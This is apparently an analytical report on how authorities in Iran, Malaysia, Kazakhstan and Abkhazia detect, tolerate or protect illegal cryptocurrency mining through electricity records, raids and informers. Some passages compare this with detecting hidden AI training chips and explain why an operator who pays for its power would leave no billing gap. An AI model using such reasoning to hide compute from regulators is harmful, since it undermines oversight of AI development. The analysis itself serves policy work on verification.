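In 2026 Tavanir announced rewards of 40 billion tomans for identifying mining farms, according to the Tehran daily Javan's *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز معادل مصرف برق ۴ استان* (2026). At the 2024 reward rate, that would pay for identifying 40,000 machines.

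The announcements give the size of the rewards but not the number of rigs that informers exposed. The rewards have had no obvious effect on total seizures. Tavanir had seized 240,000 rigs by February 2025, or about 3,600 a month since licensing began in 2019. Javan reports just over 12,500 seized in the latest four months, or about 3,100 a month. It also gives 267,000 for the Iranian year that ended in March 2026, but that is probably a running total, since Tavanir counted only 291,108 over the whole campaign. Seizures might have fallen further without the rewards, particularly if many miners stopped after the strikes of February 2026.

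A rig that earns $6 a day makes $20 in less than four days, so an owner could also afford to pay a neighbour more than $20 a machine to keep quiet.

Landlords would make better informers than neighbours, but Iran and Malaysia both give landlords reasons not to report illegal mining. When Iran discovers an illegal farm, it withdraws the property's subsidised electricity for a year. In Malaysia, TNB seeks payment for the unpaid electricity from the account holder, who is often the landlord. An owner who finds mining rigs may therefore prefer to evict the tenant quietly.

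### The raid

TNB's Special Engagement Against Losses (SEAL) unit raids suspected sites with the police. Its engineers can trace the illegal connection and measure the load, and the police can seize equipment and make arrests. In the 2019 Kuantan raids, 35 TNB staff with a search warrant from a magistrates' court targeted 33 premises and found mining at 23. TNB said that people at the other ten had learned of the raid and destroyed the evidence. Some of the ten may also never have been mines, but nobody could check afterwards.

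Officers who get into a site often find only machines, because rigs run unattended. They found nobody at the Melaka house. They also made no arrests in two raids in the state of Terengganu, where they seized 45 rigs, according to The Star's *Cops halt bitcoin syndicate’s power theft* (2025). Nationally, police made 629 arrests and seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about one arrest for every five raids and nearly 25 machines per raid.

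Parliament received those figures in July 2026, eight months after the government set up a special committee to coordinate the crackdown. The committee includes the finance ministry, the central bank and TNB. Because the figures start in 2022, they don't show how much the committee added. A new series of raids called Op Steal began producing results in May 2026, when officials cut off electricity to two houses in Kuantan, again without arrests.

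### How much power the detected mines took

TNB detected 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, and put its losses at RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion). That averages roughly RM330,000 ($80,000) per site.

Converting this to a load requires a price per kWh. *Illegal Bitcoin miners steal RM700m in power annually* (New Straits Times, 2026) reports that one of the two Kuantan houses used 40,703 kWh "daily", at a cost to TNB of RM21,000 a month. Using that much every day would mean a constant load of 1,700 kW, or more than 500 rigs in a house, so the newspaper almost certainly meant 40,703 kWh a month. That gives a price of about RM0.52 per kWh.

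At that price, RM330,000 buys about 640,000 kWh. A site that used this much in a year would have drawn an average of 73 kW, enough to run 22 rigs. Over six months, the average would have been 146 kW, enough for 44 rigs. These figures assume that TNB values all stolen power at RM0.52 per kWh and counts only electricity in its losses. At the RM0.41 implied by the 2019 Kuantan case, the full-year average would be 92 kW.

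The number of machines per raid gives an idea of how long a mine runs before it is stopped. If a typical site has 25 rigs of 3.3 kW each, it would need about ten or eleven months to use 640,000 kWh, TNB's average. A 90-day training run at the strictest of the draft AI limits would use about 281,000 kWh. If TNB's average is right, a typical mine used more than twice that much electricity before anyone stopped it.

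TNB's monthly estimates for individual raids look sound. At RM0.52 per kWh, they imply realistic loads for each machine:

| Raid | Rigs | Estimated loss per month | Implied load per rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terengganu, 2025 | 45 | RM36,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Kuantan, second house, May 2026 | 10 | RM13,700 | 3.6 kW |
| Johor, July 2026 | 71 | RM67,500 | 2.5 kW |

Totals for a mine's whole life are less reliable, because TNB has to estimate when the theft began. It claimed more than RM500,000 from Mah, the Kuantan landlord, then reduced this to RM100,000 after he met its managers. His tenant had moved in about six months earlier. Six months at RM21,000 a month, the rate for the larger Kuantan house, would come to RM126,000, so the lower claim is much more plausible. In Perlis, TNB put the loss from 259 rigs at RM15.55 million. At the monthly rates in the table, the rigs would have had to run for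 three and a half to just over six years to use that much electricity.

Some totals may not come from measurements. Bernama reports losses in Melaka of RM10.46 million from 30 cases in 2024 and RM29.63 million from 85 cases in 2025. The average loss per case is RM348,667 in the first year and RM348,588 in the second. Averages of measured losses would be very unlikely to fall within RM100 of each other, so somebody probably multiplied the number of cases by a standard loss. At RM8,000 a month, the Melaka house would have taken more than three and a half years to reach that amount. If TNB calculated part of its national total in the same way, the estimate of ten or eleven months is unreliable.

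Police figures are also much lower than the ministry's. The Star's *Shocking losses to electricity theft, bitcoin mining blamed* (2024) reports that the head of criminal investigation put losses from electricity theft between 2020 and October 2024 at about RM441 million. The ministry's total is ten times larger and covers only ten more months. The police may have counted only cases they handled.

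### More cases or more searching

Officials disagree about what a rise in detected cases means. Smart-meter cases rose every year, from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, and Fadillah said this was because "we now have the technology to detect them". In Melaka, a state official took the rise from 30 cases to 85 as a sign that miners were becoming more active. Either explanation could be true in either place, because the number of detections depends on both how many mines there are and how hard people look for them.

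TNB's count of mining cases has a different pattern. It rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, which The Star reported as a jump of nearly 300%. But the average for 2020 to 2024 was already 2,303, so most of the increase must have come early. Bitcoin's price and mining rewards changed a great deal between 2020 and 2024, so the fairly steady count may mean that TNB and the police were finding about as many mines as they had staff to inspect.

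The detected mines are also a skewed sample. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, the telecoms expert, told DW that TNB's loss figure was probably a lower bound because it covered only premises that had been found and inspected. Mines are more likely to be found if they are noisy, overload a transformer or are in areas with new meters. A quiet site that has run undetected for five years is missing from any average of how long mines last.

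TNB could learn more from records it probably already has. The number of inspections that found nothing would show whether a rise in cases came from more visits or from more mines per visit. Comparing neighbours' reports with TNB's own list of suspects would help estimate what share of mines the list covers. If half of the mines that neighbours reported were already on the list, the list would cover about half of all mines, provided that neighbours were no more likely to report a listed mine than an unlisted one. TNB could also measure how common mining is by inspecting a random sample of premises each year, though it would need a very large sample to find many mines.

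### Miners who pay for their power

Most of these methods look for electricity that nobody paid for. If the twelve rigs in the transformer example had run through a working meter, the gap would have been zero and one customer would have used an extra 28,500 kWh a month at a constant rate. That would stand out in a house, but much less in an industrial building with cold stores or pumps. Thermal cameras and noise complaints would still work, because rigs produce the same heat and noise whether or not the electricity is paid for.

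Malaysian miners have a strong reason to steal electricity. Police said the Johor syndicate could make RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month, and its electricity would have cost about RM67,500 a month. Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, the deputy minister who chaired the special committee, said he knew of no legal mining business that he would call successful. According to Sefidmou, Iranian miners switched to unmetered electricity after inspections began, which left a gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity billed instead of a large bill.

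An operator of hidden AI chips would have far less to gain from stealing electricity. At Malaysia's tariff, the electricity for a 90-day run at the strictest draft limit would cost about $35,000, while the chips would cost about $4 million. Paying the bill would remove the gap between electricity supplied and billed, and the bill would not identify the equipment. Malaysia plans to require data centres to report their AI chips and power consumption. However, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that power use alone cannot give an accurate count of the chips, because they do not always draw their rated power and the rest of the building also uses electricity.

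## Protection by officials, security bodies and power-company staff

TNB looks for mines because it loses money on them. In some other countries, people with official power have protected miners by supplying or owning a mine, warning its operators, or blocking action against it. This protection differs from tolerance, in which a government chooses not to enforce its own rule.

### How protection defeats detection

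Power-company staff can sell electricity to a mine and record it as a sale to somebody else. In the transformer example, twelve hidden rigs left a gap of 28,500 kWh a month. If an employee records that energy as a school's consumption, the gap disappears from the accounts. An outsider could still question why a school needs 39.6 kW at four in the morning, but the power company normally makes such checks, and it employs the person who made the false entry.

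An influential owner may not need to falsify anything. The owner can pay the electricity bills and house the mine in a factory that has a good reason to use many megawatts. Staff at the power company may notice that the factory uses too much power, and local officials may know why, but both groups may fear for their jobs if they report it.

A security body that runs a mine can keep inspectors out of the building. The utility can measure how much power flows into a guarded base, but it can't check whether the power runs mining rigs, radar or air conditioning.

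Private gangs can also offer armed protection. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* (2022) describes a group in Talgar, a town in Kazakhstan's Almaty region, that police accused of extortion, "patronage of illegal miners" and forcing IT specialists to run mines. One of those arrested was a serving soldier with a Kalashnikov rifle, though his arrest is not evidence that the army was involved. Police seized about $7 million of equipment. Officials valued other rigs that year at about $2,900 each. At that price, the seized equipment would amount to about 2,400 machines drawing 8 MW, a load that the local power company should have noticed.

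### Kazakhstan's inspections of February 2022

Kazakhstan had a surplus of cheap coal power until 2021, when miners leaving China helped to use it up. Officials mostly blamed grey miners for the resulting shortages, but disagreed about how much power these miners used. The energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, put it at 340 MW, compared with more than 600 MW for registered miners, according to The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. Other officials thought grey miners might be using twice as much as registered ones, McGregor (2021) reported in *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*. In January 2022, three members of parliament wrote to the government that grey miners used over 1,400 MW and about 70 registered companies used 700 MW.

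The following month, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave the Financial Monitoring Agency, which investigates financial crime, until 15 March to identify every mine in the country, according to QazaqGreen's *Mining Gambit* (2022). Teams from the energy ministry and the police were soon inspecting sites. On 21 February the ministry announced that the teams had stopped 202 MW of mining, enough power for about 61,000 rigs.

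The ministry's own breakdown, in Azernews' *Kazakhstan reveals several digital mining farms* (2022), shows that inspectors found only a third of it:

| Source of the reduction | Power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Mines identified in five regions and three cities | 67.7 |
| "Self-restrictions" in West Kazakhstan | 91 |
| "Self-restrictions" in Karaganda | 44 |
| Total | 202.7 |

"Self-restrictions" presumably means that miners reduced their own load. QazaqGreen gives 128 MW for the Turkestan region, but the ministry gave 3.28 MW. The ministry's figure is almost certainly right, because QazaqGreen's would bring the total to 327 MW.

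Sources also give different numbers of sites. The ministry counted 13 farms over five days. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* lists 34 "illegally operating objects" between 18 and 20 February, with the same total of 202 MW. Most likely, inspectors found 13 mines and the other 21 reduced their own power use. The average sizes would then be similar, at 5.2 MW for the 13 and 6.4 MW for the 21. The regions match less closely, because the government's list includes East Kazakhstan and the ministry's breakdown does not. One farm may also have contained several "objects", such as separate buildings or grid connections.

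A 5.2 MW mine holds about 1,600 rigs, over sixty times as many as police seize in an average Malaysian raid. It needs heavy transformers and a connection that somebody at the power company has to approve or ignore. The company's staff would almost certainly have known they had a large customer, though not necessarily what the customer was doing.

### The owners named in March

On 15 March the Financial Monitoring Agency announced that 106 mining operations had stopped, 51 closed by the authorities and 55 by their owners, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022). The agency suspected the 51 of evading tax and customs duties and of putting equipment in special economic zones without permission. It had opened 25 criminal cases and seized 67,000 machines worth about $193 million. At 3.3 kW each, those machines would draw 221 MW.

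CoinDesk and ForkLog's *Over 100 Bitcoin-mining firms shut down in Kazakhstan* between them name six people whom the agency linked to the mines:

- Bolat Nazarbayev, a brother of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev
- Kairat Sharipbayev, a former chairman of the state gas company QazaqGaz
- Alexander Klebanov, chairman of a power company that supplies over 2 million people
- Yerlan Nigmatulin, a businessman whose twin brother had been speaker of the lower house of parliament
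- Kairat Itegmenov, then the country's 17th richest person
- Tlegen Matkenov, a former head of an interior ministry department

The announcement was not a court finding. ForkLog lists Nazarbayev, Klebanov, Sharipbayev and Nigmatulin among the owners who closed their mines voluntarily. The agency headlined its statement as a report on illegal mining but did not directly accuse Nazarbayev of it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakh authorities criticise ex-president Nazarbayev's brother over involvement in cryptomining*. Klebanov's position doesn't prove that his company supplied a mine improperly, but a power-company chairman with an interest in mining has a conflict of interest, because his staff would be responsible for reporting suspicious loads.

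The Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023), by the journalist Peter Guest, gives the best account of how such a mine may have worked. Nigmatulin co-owned Qaz Carbon, a metals company with a plant in a zone where the state subsidised electricity to create jobs. Arman Shuraev, a political activist, says consumption data showed the company using at least three times as much power as such a plant should. An insider then told him somebody was running an unregistered mine there.

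The company's lawyer denied to Guest that any such mine existed, and Nigmatulin did not reply to requests for comment. But a worker in company overalls at the Temirtau site pointed out a new building and said it had housed the mine until a few months earlier. The worker's account gives the allegation some support beyond Shuraev, although Guest did not see any rigs.

If Shuraev is right, the power company's ordinary records were enough to raise suspicion. An activist could see from them that consumption was too high, so officials with better access could have seen it too.

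The 55 voluntary closures also let the owners avoid seizure of their equipment, which ForkLog reports they dismantled and took away. Guest heard persistent rumours that some grey miners had moved to other places in Kazakhstan where they could disguise their power use again.

Some registered miners also had help from inside the government. Sébastien Gouspillou, co-founder of the mining group BigBlock Datacenter, told Guest that a friend there had warned the company that the crackdown would go beyond cutting off electricity. The company packed up its machines and drove them to Siberia, so an inspector who arrived afterwards would have found an empty building.

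### The electricity that miners may buy

The 2023 law made improper sales easier to recognise. Miners may buy the national grid's surplus at auction, import electricity, generate their own off the grid, or buy from certain renewable plants, according to the head of the miners' association in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting cryptocurrency mining to its developing*. The surplus is mostly available at night, so a miner who relies on it has to leave rigs idle for much of the day. All sales from the grid must go through a single state buyer, so a power company that secretly supplies a miner directly is breaking the law even if the miner is licensed and pays in full.

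In 2025 investigators announced that companies in the East Kazakhstan region had for two years supplied miners with electricity intended for households and social facilities. The illegal profit was 9 billion tenge, according to Narikbaeva's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms*, or about $16.5 million, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Kazakhstan Authorities Bust $16.5M Illegal Power Scheme for Crypto Miners*. Investigators identified one suspect, who had allegedly spent the proceeds on two apartments and four cars. A court froze these assets.

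Both reports say that miners received more than 50 megawatt-hours, about as much as a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people uses in a year. That can't be right, because 50 MWh is less than a single 3.3 kW rig uses in two years. The officials probably meant a load of 50 megawatts:

| | 50 MWh in total | 50 MW for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supplied | 50,000 kWh | 876 million kWh |
| Price implied by 9 billion tenge | 180,000 tenge per kWh | about 10 tenge per kWh |
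| Rigs it could run for two years | less than one | about 15,000 |
| Yearly use per person in a city of 60,000 | under 1 kWh | about 7,300 kWh |

A price of 10 tenge is realistic. The members of parliament who wrote in January 2022 complained that a mine at the Shardara hydroelectric plant was paying 11 tenge while households and public bodies paid 15 to 25. If the 9 billion tenge was the suppliers' profit, the miners in East Kazakhstan must have paid more than 10 tenge, but far less than 180,000.

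The comparison with a city also makes sense for 50 MW. A government briefing paper puts national consumption in 2021 at 113.89 billion kWh, or about 6,000 kWh for each of Kazakhstan's 19 million people. That average includes heavy industry, so a mainly residential city would use less per person. The legal limit of "1 megawatt-hour" that Narikbaeva quotes from the agency is probably also a mistake for 1 megawatt.

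A 50 MW load is large even for AI training. It could power about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about eight months to reach the loosest of the draft AI limits. The miners in East Kazakhstan had that much power for three times as long, but it was spread over several firms, and an AI developer would also need the chips.

Because the miners were paying for the power, it would not have shown up as a loss. Investigators would have had to compare what households and social facilities were supposed to receive with what they actually used, or trace the payments. Two agencies outside the power industry exposed the scheme: the Financial Monitoring Agency and the National Security Committee, Kazakhstan's domestic security service.

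Since 1 August 2026, mining companies that join a state scheme may buy electricity directly from power producers at regulated prices if they give the state 10% of their coins after electricity costs, according to Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*. This gives miners a legal way to get steady power, but it also means that a direct sale to a miner is no longer suspicious in itself. Inspectors have to check whether the buyer belongs to the scheme and received only the power it was entitled to.

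### Iran's licences and the Revolutionary Guards

Iran legalised mining in 2019 to earn foreign currency under sanctions. According to JCFA's *The Black-Market Drain* (2025), licensed miners need a permit from the industry ministry, pay a tariff linked to the price of exported electricity, and have to sell their coins to the central bank. Unlicensed miners pay less for power, or nothing, and keep their coins.

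The yearly shutdown of licensed mines makes the difference larger. A rig that earns $6 a day brings in $2,190 over a full year. A licensed rig that stands idle for the four-month summer peak earns about $1,460, and its owner also pays more for electricity. An ordinary household therefore has a good reason to mine without a licence, whether or not anybody protects it.

The shutdown order also has little effect on unlicensed miners, who cause most of the trouble, because, as JCFA points out, the energy ministry cannot switch off mines it doesn't know about. Kazakhstan had the same difficulty in January 2022, when the national grid operator, KEGOC, cancelled all planned supplies to miners for a week. Grey miners had no planned supplies to cancel, and the members of parliament complained that these miners kept overloading the grid.

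A more serious accusation in Iran is that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with extensive business interests, runs mines or shields other people's. The available evidence concerns three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Iranian state profits from licensed mining | Licensed miners have to sell their coins to the central bank | Documented |
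| The Guards use cryptocurrency | American sanctions on the exchange Nobitex | An official accusation |
| The Guards run or shield mines | Neither the licensing rules nor the Nobitex sanctions establish it | An allegation |

The United States sanctioned Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in 2026. It accused the exchange of helping to process hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Guards, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). The US government is hostile to Iran and can impose sanctions without a trial. Even if the accusation is true, the Guards could have bought the coins or received them as payment for oil or other goods, rather than mined them. An exchange doesn't need to know which machine mined the coins it handles.

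JCFA, an Israeli policy institute with an interest in publicising misconduct by the Guards, doesn't mention them in its account of illegal mining, which it blames on cheap electricity and overwhelmed enforcement. The omission is only weak evidence against the allegation, because the article is short and mainly about the electricity supply.

Better evidence could come from the blockchain, which anyone can read. Mining pools pay their members at addresses on it, so an investigator who knew that an address belonged to the Guards could check whether a pool was paying it. Such payments would show that the Guards were receiving mining income, but not where the rigs were. Proving that the Guards shielded a mine would require other evidence, such as a power contract for a guarded site or testimony from inspectors whom soldiers had turned away.

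### Could weak enforcement explain it?

Mines can also survive because the state is bad at finding them. That alone probably explains how most rigs in Iran survive. Hundreds of thousands of machines, many in homes and small workshops, would overwhelm most police forces, and it is hard to imagine that every owner has a protector.

There is also evidence of weak enforcement in Kazakhstan. Turganov, a member of parliament, wrote to the government in November 2021 that he could see no effective measures against grey miners and no proper coordination between agencies. The deputy energy minister promised that month to limit the miners' electricity but did not explain how the authorities would find them, according to Euronews (2021). The law was unclear even to members of parliament. Turganov wrote that mining had been completely legal since 2020, but two months later his colleagues wrote that the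 law prohibited it and that large companies got around the ban by renting out computing capacity to others.

One mine in the capital, Astana, ran for two years disguised as an engine-processing centre. Investigators seized 1,257 pieces of mining equipment and a transformer substation, and said the mine used as much electricity as a residential district, according to Orda.kz's *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation*. If each piece was a 3.3 kW rig, the load was about 4 MW. A court found three residents guilty of illegal business activity, but the report does not mention anyone protecting the mine.

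However, the mine may not have run at that power for the whole two years. The authorities said it had produced coins worth 143 million tenge, or roughly $300,000. At $6 a day each, 1,257 rigs would earn that in about 40 days. Either the authorities traced only some of the coins, or most of the rigs were idle for much of the time, which would have made the mine harder to notice.

Protection should leave a different pattern from weak enforcement. If mines survive only because officials lack the means to find them, officials should close the biggest ones first, because those are the easiest to see. If protection matters, some very large mines should stay open even though officials have enough information to find them, then close soon after their owners lose influence.

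The speed of the Kazakh closures suggests that the mines had been protected, or at least that officials had lacked the will to close them. Inspectors identified 68 MW of mining in five days, and 106 operations had stopped within about five weeks of the president's order. The inspectors used little new technology. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry developed comprehensive measures* shows that the ministry was still planning to list organisations and their past electricity use. Officials could probably have found many of the same mines months earlier.

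But officials who lack the will to act against miners are not always protecting them. Kazakhstan had welcomed miners, and in an October 2021 report the government expected them to bring in $1.5 billion over five years, according to McGregor. About 100 mining businesses had registered with Astana Hub, a state technology park whose members paid little tax and imported equipment duty-free. The park's head told Guest that nobody had foreseen the problem. In May 2022 the first deputy prime minister, Roman Sklyar, told parliament that a ministry was checking whether these companies had qualified and would take measures against the officials responsible. A badly written rule or an official's negligence could explain the tax breaks without any corruption.

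Protection is also hard to rule out, because an effective protector never appears in the case file. The Astana mine may have had one. Investigators could look for signs of protection by checking whether mines with well-connected owners lasted longer than others of the same size. They would need the opening date, power use and ownership of all 106 operations, not just the names of six prominent people.

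### The timing of the Kazakh closures

Nursultan Nazarbayev ruled Kazakhstan for nearly thirty years until he stepped down in 2019, and he and his associates remained powerful afterwards. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices grew into protests against corruption and his continuing influence. At least 225 people died. Tokayev then moved against the old elite, and the inspections began in February.

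bne IntelliNews points out that the list of mine owners appeared two days after the arrest of Kairat Satybaldy, a nephew of the former president. The timing suggests that the Nazarbayev family's influence had been protecting some mines, and that officials felt free to act once that influence was gone. It could also mean that Tokayev used the mining crackdown to embarrass his rivals, who may have been protecting no more mines than anyone else. Both explanations could be true, since a mine that really breaks the law can also be a convenient reason to attack its owner.

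The unrest can't explain the whole crackdown, though. In November 2021, two months before the protests, the government had announced that it would limit grey miners' electricity. A serious grid failure in late January also gave it an urgent reason to act. The change in political power better explains the names on the list than the decision to look for mines.

Fear of prosecution is a more likely reason than lost income for 55 owners to have closed in the weeks before the president's deadline. Bitcoin had fallen from more than $65,000 in November 2021 to around $35,000 at the start of 2022, which nearly halved a mine's income, and some owners may have closed because of that. But a mine on heavily subsidised power would probably still have made money, and it would be a strange coincidence if all 55 had given up for commercial reasons just before the deadline.

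bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* reports that the government cut off even mines run by relatives of people in power. This is some evidence that Tokayev was not only attacking rivals, because in that case his allies' mines should have survived. The evidence would be stronger with names and dates, since people who were in power in December 2021 may have lost it by the following March.

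Protection continued after the closures. The East Kazakhstan diversion lasted for about two years before investigators announced it in 2025, so it probably began in 2023, after the Nazarbayev family had lost much of its influence and the new law had come into force. By then the miners were getting their help from power companies.

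## Governments that promote, tolerate and ban mining by turns

Kazakhstan welcomed miners in 2021 and was closing their sites in early 2022. Abkhazia and Venezuela have changed course more often, and each has at different times invited miners, ignored them and banned them. Their histories give some idea of what makes a government start enforcing a rule it has neglected.

### Abkhazia's first ban and brief legalisation

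Mining spread in Abkhazia because hardly anybody paid for electricity. IWPR's *Cryptocurrency Threatens Abkhazia's Energy Access* reports that the price was among the lowest in the world and that most residents didn't pay even that. In January 2023 residents paid only 10 million roubles (about $132,000), a record low, according to JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia*. The region was using about 11 million kWh a day, so they paid roughly 0.03 roubles per kWh. At that average rate, electricity for a 3.3 kW rig would cost about three US cents a day.

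Abkhazia's government first banned mining in 2018. According to JAMnews' *Abkhazia bans cryptocurrency mining*, it did so because electricity was short and because no law covered the business, so the farms paid no tax. Chernomorenergo, the power company, had already disconnected 15 farms that together used as much electricity as the whole Sukhumi region. JAMnews expected the ban to last a very long time because both problems looked hard to solve.

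The ban lasted about two years at most, after which companies could apply for permission to mine. The government had long planned to legalise mining if miners paid tax, which would have dealt with the second problem but not the first. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* traces the present trouble to the decision to legalise mining, which the government soon regretted but could not undo. One miner told JAMnews that he bought a rig while mining was legal and kept it running after the ban returned. He did not consider himself a criminal, because the rig used no more power than an oil heater.

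### A temporary ban that never ends

Abkhazia reinstated the ban in December 2020, as the Inguri hydropower plant, its main source of electricity, was about to close for months of repairs. Mikhail Logua, then head of Chernomorenergo, told IWPR that electricity consumption had stayed as high as the year before even during the pandemic shutdown, and he blamed mining.

The cabinet meant the new ban to be temporary. It was due to expire around the end of May 2021, but parliament extended it that spring and added steep fines for illegal electricity use, according to *Abkhazia Bans Bitcoin Mining Shortly After Legalizing It* (2021). The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Abkhazia Extends Crypto Mining Ban Till End of Year* reports that the cabinet then extended it to March 2022 and, in April 2022, to the end of that year. The latest extension runs to the end of 2026.

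Meanwhile, officials were still planning for legal mining. In 2021 the economy minister, Christina Ozgan, wanted to import more Russian electricity and set up sites where miners could connect legally, according to Bitcoin News' *Abkhazia Extends Internet Restrictions for Cryptocurrency Miners*. Miners who heard this and saw the ban come up for renewal every year or so had good reason to keep their rigs.

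The government also planned criminal charges and fines of almost $8,000, about a year's average pay, according to *Abkhazia to Criminalize Crypto Mining and Extend ‘Temporary’ Ban*. Public officials who mined would face the heaviest penalties, probably because the government suspected that some of them were mining.

### Russia's price for electricity

For years Russia supplied electricity to cover Abkhazia's winter shortages and paid for it through aid. Mining therefore cost the Abkhaz government very little until Russia limited the supply.

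Russia allowed Abkhazia 250 million kWh of electricity for January 2023, but the region used about 11 million kWh a day, or about 340 million in total. On 6 February, when mining had been banned for more than two years, President Aslan Bzhania set up a headquarters against illegal mining, led by the prime minister. Within three weeks the security forces had seized more than a thousand rigs, including 171 from a car repair shop near Chernomorenergo's building.

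Later that year Russia began to charge Abkhazia for electricity. It asked for 3.90 roubles (4.2 cents) per kWh and billed Abkhazia 900 million roubles for November and December 2023, according to JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia*. If households paid as much each month as they did in January 2023, two months of their payments would cover about 2% of that bill. The 350 million kWh that Chernomorenergo attributes to mining would cost nearly 1.4 billion roubles at Russia's price.

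Miners could have afforded Russia's price, which was well below 7.6 cents, the break-even price for a rig earning $6 a day. But to charge miners, Abkhazia would have needed working meters and customers who paid their bills. The government wanted to borrow 1.5 billion roubles for meters, and Kan Kvarchia, a member of parliament, called the plan a scam. According to JAMnews, practically everybody opposed a higher tariff. Banning mining was probably easier than making the whole population pay for electricity.

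In late 2024 Russia cut off Abkhazia's cheap power and almost all its funding, for reasons that had little to do with mining. An investment agreement signed that October would have exempted Russian investors from property and profit taxes for eight years, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Abkhazia's Parliament votes down controversial investment agreement with Russia* (2024). Protesters stormed the parliament building, Bzhania resigned, and parliament rejected the deal in December. By 11 December Abkhazia had no electricity, because low water had stopped the Inguri plant and the government could not pay for Russian power, according to Benson's *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side* (2024).

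On 16 December, during the blackout, parliament gave a first reading to a bill that would ban mining completely and make it a crime, according to Interfax's *Abkhaz Interior Ministry to set up special unit to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024). A week later Russia began sending free "humanitarian" electricity at the request of the acting president, Badra Gunba. At about the same time, Gunba ordered the creation of a special police unit to counter mining. Russia may have asked for a crackdown in return, but the blackout was reason enough for one.

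### The killing of a deputy and the gap for small hydroelectric plants

The bill then went to a committee. At a meeting about it that December, the deputy Adgur Kharazia, a fierce opponent of mining, shot dead his colleague Golandzia and wounded Kvarchia, according to JAMnews. Eyewitnesses said they had been arguing about whether to ban all mining or to allow it at small hydroelectric plants. Benson, writing just after the killing, thought the motive was unclear but probably connected to the economic turmoil. He added that the blackouts were costing influential local groups money while Bitcoin was at record prices.

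The disputed exemption already existed in practice. The cabinet's ban covers the use of mining rigs, but in early 2025 the only penalties were for connecting them illegally to Chernomorenergo's grid. Anyone running rigs on power from a separate small hydroelectric plant could therefore mine without penalty.

A government could reasonably exempt miners who use off-grid hydroelectric plants, since they take no power from their neighbours and don't overload transformers. But in a winter shortage, those plants could supply homes if they were connected to the grid. An exemption would also make it harder to stop rigs at the border, because importers could say the rigs were going to a hydroelectric plant.

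Miners on the grid used a different legal gap. They faced criminal charges only if a farm used more than 300 kW (JAMnews prints "kilowatt-hours"), enough for about 90 rigs. The interior minister, Robert Kiut, complained that whenever police found a farm of that size, its several owners had divided the power among themselves and so received only administrative penalties. He wanted to hold the property's owner or tenant responsible.

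### The "influential person" at Akarmara

The best-known case of suspected protection in Abkhazia is a farm in Akarmara, a former coal-mining village, that became publicly known around the time of Russia's 900-million-rouble bill. People on social media claimed it had 500 rigs and belonged to an influential person close to President Bzhania. A week later the interior ministry named two ordinary local residents as the owners.

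JAMnews probably reversed the figures when it wrote that the ministry counted "500, not 108" machines. Readers accused the ministry of having "corrected" its report, which makes sense only if the ministry gave the lower figure. Aiashara, an Abkhaz Telegram channel, also used 108 in its calculations.

The number of rigs could have determined the penalty, if the 300 kW limit for criminal charges already applied. At 3.3 kW each, 108 rigs draw 356 kW, so two equal owners would have 178 kW each and escape criminal charges. With 500 rigs, they would have 825 kW each. However, Aiashara calculated that the 108 machines, which were built for industrial mining, used more than 21,000 kWh a day, or about 8 kW each. That would put both owners over the limit even with only 108 rigs.

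There is no public evidence of who the influential person was. Aiashara, citing unofficial sources, reported that the head of the district administration resigned because of the discovery. If true, this is more informative than the rumours about the number of rigs, but he may have resigned for failing to notice the farm rather than for protecting it.

Most Abkhaz miners who are caught have no such friends. A man whom JAMnews calls Beslan kept one 3.5 kW rig on the balcony of his flat. He had paid 150,000 roubles ($1,500) for it in the summer of 2024 and expected to recover the money in six months. Police took the rig, and a television crime report showed his home. JAMnews wrote that the authorities generally caught only small miners, since officially there were no large farms. Many Abkhazians believed that the authorities knew the large miners very well and did not want to shut them down.

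### Abkhazia at the end of 2026

The ban has probably achieved more than its critics acknowledge. In late 2025 the authorities said electricity consumption had fallen by almost a third in the three years since mining peaked, according to Caucasian Knot, a news site that covers the region. JAMnews put yearly consumption at about 3 billion kWh in the winter of 2023–24 (though it printed the unit as "megawatts"). A fall of nearly a third from that level would be close to a billion kWh a year, or a steady load of about 110 MW. Power cuts also reduce consumption, so the fall wasn't all due to less mining, but a fall of that size is hard to explain unless some large mining farms closed.

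Small mines are still common. In November 2026 Said Blabba, head of sales at Chernomorenergo, said almost 13,000 rigs were running. He said inspectors had found no large farms because the equipment had moved into private homes, which they cannot enter without a court's permission, Caucasian Knot reports. His count matches the load the energy minister estimated in 2024. Either two years of raids had not changed the total, or the company got its count by dividing the old load by the power of one rig.

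Recent seizures fit Blabba's description. In September police found 45 rigs in a private home in the village of Pakuash, according to Apsnypress's *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026), and customs officers found 19 in a house in Ochamchira. At the end of November the authorities found three in a flat in Tkuarchal. If the average mine had 20 rigs, 13,000 rigs would be spread over 650 homes, and inspectors would need a court's permission for each.

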